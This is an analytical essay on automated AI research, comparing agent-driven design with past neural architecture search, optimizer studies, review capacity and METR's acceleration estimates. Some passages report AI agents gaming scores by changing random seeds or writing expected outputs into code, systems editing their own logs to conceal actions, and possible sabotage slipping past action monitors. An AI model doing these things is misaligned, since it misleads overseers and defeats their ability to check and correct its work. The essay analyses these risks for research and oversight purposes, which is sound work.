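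Later work on optimizers shows how competing groups can improve an explanation. Wen, Hall and colleagues extrapolated from their results that the optimizer Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) then found that Muon beat AdamW in models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. However, they used very large batches, which AdamW handles poorly, and far more training data than the extrapolation assumed, so their result does not settle which optimizer would do better under the original conditions.

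*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) examines weight decay as a possible cause of the shrinking speed-up. In many layers, later operations in the network cancel out the overall size, or length, of the weight matrix, so only its direction matters. A training step of length 1 turns a matrix of length 100 by about 0.01 radians, but a matrix of length 200 by half as much. Weight decay limits the matrix's length and so indirectly sets how fast its direction changes. The paper's method, Hyperball, controls this rate directly by fixing the lengths of both the weight matrix and the update. With Hyperball, Muon's speed-up at 1.2 billion parameters was 20–30% instead of about 10%.

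A month later, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, tested where Hyperball's advantage comes from. They recorded how far it turned the weights at each step, relative to the size of the update, and adjusted the learning rate of ordinary Muon to match. This reproduced part of Hyperball's behaviour, including its slow start, which suggests that Hyperball differs mainly in how far it turns the weights, not in choosing a better direction. The paper mostly supports the explanation from Wen, Dang and colleagues, and adds that the learning-rate schedule still needs care.

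Even a well-tested ranking can depend on the test conditions. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) reports that the optimizer that did best at the smallest batch size lost to another at the largest, although the researchers had retuned both. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison with equal amounts of data, but AdamW did better on language when both had equal training time. An engineer who justifies Muon by its speed therefore has to say whether that speed is measured by data used or by training time.

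### What could human research add?

Human research has four features that might lead to better reasons for its designs: people can question the authors, researchers share a body of theory, new designs appear more slowly, and rivals check the results.

There is little evidence that questioning authors helps. Narang and colleagues asked the researchers behind 12 techniques to check the code, and six replied. All six confirmed that the code was correct, but that doesn't explain why the techniques should work. Asking Shazeer in 2020 why gated layers work would not have helped, because nobody knew. Agents can write misleading accounts of their work, but an engineer can at least rerun their decisions.

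Shared theory has helped in some cases. Qiu and colleagues used it to derive learning-rate rules for Muon and similar optimizers, with a few lines of algebra each. When HybridNorm failed at 3 billion parameters, Zhao, Lu and colleagues could connect the failure to a known weakness in how it normalizes signals. But for gated layers and batch normalization, the better theory came years after the method. Language models have been trained on much of the same theory, so agents could use it too. It is harder to get them to derive a prediction and test it before they accept an explanation.

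People produce designs more slowly, which should give them more time to test each choice, but this is an assumption. After six years of gated layers, *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* still found that nobody had directly tested whether it matters that SwiGLU's gate grows without limit for large positive inputs, a basic feature of the design. Agents can also test choices faster than people can. Removing each of the 15 kept changes in Karpathy's chart in turn, with ten seeds per version and ten for the complete program, would take 160 five-minute runs, or about 13 hours. The 83 original experiments took about seven hours. At this small scale, the agent only needs an instruction to run the ablations.

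Gencoglu and colleagues suggest having researchers state their reasons before they run experiments. Reviewers would judge a paper by its hypothesis and planned experiments before the experiments began, and the journal would publish it whatever the results. Gencoglu and colleagues concede that there are too few good reviewers to do this for every paper. Getting reasons stated first would be easier with agents, because a harness can block an experiment until the agent has recorded a prediction.

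Replication by rivals has the best evidence behind it. Other researchers found that the account of batch normalization was mistaken, that the modifications did not transfer and that the optimizer speed-ups were inflated. This correction can be slow and probably reaches famous methods first. A second agent could attempt a replication within hours, but if it runs on the same language model, it may share the first agent's mistaken beliefs. Human rivals can also build a reputation by finding errors. An agent rewarded only for a higher score has no such incentive, so builders would have to reward some agents for refuting others.

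### The share of choices with a tested reason

A fair comparison would take a human design and an agent's design and calculate, for each,

choices with a tested reason / all choices.

A reason for a design choice counts as tested if someone derived a prediction from it that could have failed, and checked whether it held. The check need not be an ablation. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that an ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that studying the method's errors can also help.

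The feed-forward layer shows how such a count might go. Its gate has a measured benefit and a partly tested mechanism. The choice of Swish over GELU has neither, and Zhao, Lu and colleagues found no detectable difference between the two. The layer's width seems to be left over from Shazeer's experiment. Shazeer made the gated layer a third narrower only to keep the comparison fair, and the 2026 baseline of Zhao, Lu and colleagues still has nearly that width (5,632 units, where the same rule gives 5,461). Shazeer also left out the constant terms that such layers often include, because the existing code did. So only one of these four choices has a tested reason, and only if a partly tested mechanism counts.

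Nobody appears to have published the share of choices in a finished system that have good reasons, for either human or automated research. The closest figures measure something else. Zhao, Lu and colleagues counted how many proposed modifications help. Sun and colleagues looked for evidence that human code changes worked as intended, but only in ordinary software. Wijaya tested whether an agent's changes transferred to other data, but not why they helped.

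The designs in the count would also have to be the same age. The gated layer would have scored zero out of four in 2020, and nobody has had time to explain a design that an agent produced last month.

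## What does the architecture-search record imply for automated AI research and development?

The number of unexplained designs depends on how much of their research AI developers now delegate to agents. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026, agents at AI companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

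In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic, which develops Claude, proposes regular reporting on how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported Anthropic's first results in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the model did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. One Claude model investigated how staff did each kind of task and another graded the level of automation, so a mistake that both models tend to make could have distorted the figures.

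OpenAI similarly reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*

People still supply the goals, and they still seem to be better than models at judging research. *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff supply the goal of an engineering task but no longer need to supply the method. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. The model Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50% and the estimated agreement among researchers is 77%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had models design new evaluations and its staff score them (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant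 model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### An argument for concern

The history of architecture search suggests an argument that agents will fill AI systems with choices nobody can explain:

1. Automated research keeps a change because a score rose.
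2. A score alone gives no further reason for the change.
3. Recovering a reason costs more than producing a change.
4. Human review does not grow with the output.
5. So unexplained choices accumulate.

Karpathy's loop and most of the harnesses compared earlier do keep changes because of a score. At AI companies, however, people also judge results before adopting them, and they can consider factors besides the score, as Chen, Liang and colleagues did when they chose Lion partly for its simplicity. This human review weakens the premise for large changes, such as a new optimizer. It weakens the premise less for small changes, because someone who approves a finished recipe has rarely considered each setting. Companies will also probably delegate work with a clear score first. As Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning has improved models most in coding and mathematics, where a computer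 can check the answer.

A higher score is a reason to keep a change, and often the only one anyone needs. An engineer can use a learning rate of 0.05 without knowing why 0.06 is worse, but can't tell from the score when to stop using 0.05. Agents often have other reasons too, because they know the literature. When GPT-6 Astra partly reimplemented SDPO, for example, it had access to published evidence in favour of the method, though its write-up never mentioned it. Agents may therefore have reasons that the scores don't reveal, and some of these survive if builders keep the transcripts.

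Karpathy's chart allows a rough check of the claim about compute. The agent made 83 runs to find 15 improvements, or about 5.5 runs each. Ablating all 15 with ten seeds per version takes 160 runs, or about 11 each. Measuring a change's causal contribution therefore takes about twice as many runs as finding the change, and ten seeds reliably detect only effects larger than about 1.3 times the seed noise. Detecting effects half the size of the noise takes 64 runs per version, which brings the total to about 12 times the number of runs used to find the changes. Finding the mechanism would take still more compute.

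Agents can do this work without taking much of anyone's time, but it does take compute. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which progress on algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If agents multiply the labour and compute grows as before, compute becomes the scarcer input, and each ablation displaces a test of a new idea. In the same model, reasons that require only labour become easy to record, since an agent can write down a prediction before an experiment, or name the paper an idea came from, with almost no compute. The premise therefore holds for causal contributions and mechanisms, but not for an agent's stated reasons.

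There is good evidence that human review is falling behind. Favaro and Clark report that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If total review time has stayed the same, each line gets an eighth as much of it. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that people don't have enough attention to monitor all the agents companies hope to use. Anthropic's safety monitoring already works under this limit. According to IT之家, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of these reach a person.

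Additional agents could review the work, but this would rely on their research judgement, and models showed weak judgement in tests by METR and by Baig and colleagues. People could also review a random sample. With 400 changes, they could estimate the share without a recorded reason to within about 5 percentage points, whether the agents made 10,000 changes or 10 million. The amount of review needed to estimate this share therefore does not have to grow with output, though the amount needed to find every unexplained choice does.

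Even if all four premises hold, the number of unexplained choices may level off, because developers discard old code. Suppose each generation of models adds *u* unexplained choices, and developers remove or explain a share *r* of the existing ones. The total *N* then changes from one generation to the next according to

*N*ₙₑₓₜ = (1 − *r*)*N* + *u*,

and settles at *u*/*r*. With 100 additions and a removal rate of 20%, it settles at 500. If the additions double with each generation and the removal rate stays the same, it never settles. Nobody seems to have measured *r* for an AI company. It may be low for parts that work, since model builders kept roughly Shazeer's feed-forward width for six years after a comparison in which its only purpose was fairness.

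### How far does the comparison with architecture search go?

The most discouraging results on NAS came from search spaces full of good designs, where the choice of cell hardly affected accuracy. In open-ended code, by contrast, a careless edit can stop a program from running, and a good one can improve it by much more than the best DARTS cell improved on an average one. TuNAS's advantage over random search also grew with the size of the search space. A large gain by a research agent may therefore be better evidence for the change than selection was for a cell in the DARTS space.

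Open-ended code also gives an agent more ways to raise the score without improving the system. ENAS could choose a poor cell, but it couldn't change the random seed or write the expected outputs into the program, both of which agents have done. With NAS, an engineer could usually go straight to asking what produced the score, but an engineer who inherits an agent's design first has to check whether the score is genuine.

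Unlike architecture search, agents can draw on the literature, which helps because a published technique comes with published evidence. But agents running on the same language model share its errors, so ten of them choosing a technique is much weaker evidence than ten independent choices. Wijaya's molecule designs also showed that a recurring pattern can appear necessary when it isn't.

The NAS lesson applies less to automated AI research mainly because agents can run ablations. The ENAS controller could not test its own choices, but an agent can remove a component and measure the result, as DAGLoop does. Whether a design comes with this evidence therefore depends largely on whether the builders ask for it and pay for the compute. Agents' written reasoning helps less. It suggests explanations to test, but Owen and Bye found that it can also hide what happened.

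Design rationale will be harder to recover for frontier models than for NAS cells, because nobody will train thousands of variants for others to study and companies keep most of their designs private. Outsiders also did much of the correcting of the NAS record, by rerunning published code. Even evaluators of AI companies face limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, which could partly replace independent replication if the evaluators' remit includes design choices.

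Unlike NAS cells, which classified images and had no part in the next search, a language model that agents help to build may power the next generation of agents. AISI points out that each generation shapes the next more as AI does a larger share of the work. A bias like DARTS's bias toward skip connections could then persist because the biased system also designs its successor. This is speculation, since none of the experiments described here followed agents through several generations of models.

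Architecture search is therefore a poor basis for predicting how good agents' designs will be, but a better guide to how people misjudge them. Researchers credited the search with gains that came from other sources, and stopped only when someone ran the right baseline.

### What harm could unexplained choices do?

The best-documented harm is failure outside the tested conditions. All six winning programs that Chen, Ge and colleagues took from ten-minute searches did worse than the original program when trained for an hour. Engineers noticed because they tested the programs under the new conditions. A choice that fails only in rare conditions could go unnoticed for much longer. There is strong evidence that such choices exist in small models, but it is conjecture that they have caused serious failures in deployed systems.

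Automated research also produces useless complexity. The evolved program behind Lion had eight statements that had no effect. The larger worry is that later work comes to depend on a useless part. Suppose the invented gate does nothing useful except shrink the output of every layer, and an agent then chooses a learning rate that suits the smaller outputs. Deleting the gate now makes training unstable, so the gate looks important in an ablation of the finished script. An engineer would have to remove the gate and retune the learning rate together to discover that neither the gate nor that particular learning rate is needed. This could happen easily, and software teams have long complained about similar dependencies, but there is no estimate of how much harm they do in AI research.

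A change could also have side effects on safety that nobody looked for. A loop that scores only prediction error on text doesn't measure whether a change makes a model more willing to deceive its users. Selection should leave an unmeasured property no better or worse on average if it is unrelated to the score, but will reliably make it worse if the two conflict. For example, an agent that has to reduce serving costs might remove a step that also helped to catch harmful requests. This risk is still mostly conjecture. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

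Unexplained choices could make deliberate sabotage harder to find. Suppose one change in 10,000 is harmful, and reviewers investigate every change that lacks a known reason. They would have to examine about 200 harmless changes if 2% of the harmless changes lacked a reason, and about 5,000 if half did. A saboteur might also supply a plausible reason for the harmful change, and this kind of review would then miss it.

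The evidence that AI agents sabotage design choices is indirect. Piper reports that AI systems have edited their own logs to conceal what they did, sometimes without anyone asking them to. IT之家 reports that a monitor at Anthropic checks agents' actions before they take effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of them in August. Such a monitor is unlikely to recognize a harmful training setting, because the harm appears only later, in the trained model. It remains a conjecture that an agent would choose such a setting on purpose.

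### Which gains come from automated research?

Forecasters of AI progress can also credit automation with gains that had other causes. This happened in architecture search, where about half of MnasNet's published lead over MobileNetV2 came from training. For AI research as a whole, METR has made the most thorough attempt to separate the causes. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The table shows the estimates based on an index of benchmark scores, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

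| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Presumably only the first explanation would mean that the acceleration is smaller than it looks.

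These figures measure how fast the models improved. To decide how much of the acceleration AI caused, METR had to rule out other causes. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for crediting AI. Outsiders therefore can't check this attribution, and attributing improvements to their causes is the step that went wrong most often in architecture search.

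An error in the acceleration estimate also grows when forecasters use it to calculate other quantities. Cotra treats capability growth as the sum of growth in training compute and growth in the efficiency of algorithms. Suppose each normally accounts for half. For total growth to double while compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Under the model described earlier, in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, this takes 3² = 9 times as much research labour. If the true acceleration is 1.4, algorithms improve 1.8 times as fast and the labour needed is 1.8² ≈ 3.2 times the usual amount. Reducing the acceleration by 30% therefore reduces the labour needed by almost two thirds.

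The attribution also matters in practice because, as Cotra explains, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that applies when progress doubles and AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to more compute or other inputs. Early in November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon meet this threshold. In an amended filing of 10 November, it said it had done so. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones.

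Forecasters can also underestimate the speed-up from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The NAS record is a good reason to ask for ablations before accepting METR's 80%, but it isn't evidence that the true figure is low. A company could get some of the missing evidence by training small models with and without the changes its agents proposed in a given quarter. It would still have to estimate what people would have found in the same time without agents.

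### Are performance checks enough?

One reply to these worries is that a system only has to work. Engineers used batch normalization successfully for years with a mistaken explanation of why it worked, and they could also use an agent's designs without a correct explanation if the designs pass thorough tests.

The best support for this reply comes from recent mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so mathematicians could be sure of the result before they understood it. Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

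*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) has a similar history. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and researchers had assumed that solving it takes time essentially proportional to the square of the list's length. An internal Anthropic model proved this assumption false, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the proof. Their paper lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. Here, people quickly recovered a clearer argument from a machine-produced proof.

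A checked proof establishes its theorem for every case the theorem covers, including those nobody has tried, regardless of how the AI found the proof. Anyone who simplifies the proof to understand it can have the new version checked against the same statement, which would catch any error they introduced. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

Machine learning has a few partial equivalents. If an agent rewrites code to run faster, a program can sometimes prove that the old and new versions always give the same output, and people can then trust the change without knowing the agent's reasons. Some training methods also have proven properties, such as Lion's limit on the size of the weights. But most design choices are meant to make a model better, and there is no formal definition of "better" to check them against.

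A held-out test set comes closest for those choices. Suppose researchers fix *k* designs in advance and test them all on *n* new examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, guarantees with probability at least 1 − *δ* that every design's test accuracy is within

√(ln(2*k*/*δ*) / 2*n*)

of its true accuracy. With 10,000 examples and *δ* = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one design and 2.3 points for 1,000. The guarantee holds however strange the designs are and whoever produced them, so in this respect the test set does play the checker's part.

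The test-set guarantee fails in two common situations. If an agent uses the test scores to choose its next design, the formula no longer applies, because it requires designs fixed in advance. The guarantee also covers only examples drawn in the same way as the test set, so it gives no assurance about longer training, a larger model or users who behave differently. A known mechanism would help to predict the effects of those changes.

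Performance checks are probably enough when people use a system under the conditions in which they tested it and can replace it cheaply if it fails. A small image classifier in a factory might meet both conditions. Performance checks are not enough when people will use a model in situations its developers did not anticipate, or when the property that matters has no good test. An explanation of each design choice could suggest which situations to test next, though even a perfect explanation would not show that such a model is safe.

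### What evidence would help?

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop on where automated AI research is heading. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the participants did not agree on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to level off. They also started from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data could fit more than one view and may not settle the disagreement.

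METR's later findings don't settle whether research depends mainly on the number of experiments or on judgement. One could cite the doubled rate of progress at Anthropic for the first view, or the AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless for the second. METR saw the private evidence and writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The workshop report nevertheless recommends collecting indicators more systematically, because existing benchmarks are insufficient and most information depends on what companies choose to release. GovAI wants companies to report the extent of automation, the pace of progress, how they divide their research spending, and whether they use AI systems in high-stakes research decisions. The last item would help show whether people still make the decisions AISI says they make.

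None of these indicators measures how many design choices have a tested reason. A company could estimate that share from a few hundred randomly chosen changes, by checking whether the agent recorded a prediction before the experiment and whether anyone later tried to refute it. Anthropic has already sorted about 15,000 research tasks to measure how much of the work Claude does, so a sample of this size should be feasible. It would be harder to find reviewers who can tell a real test from one the change was bound to pass.
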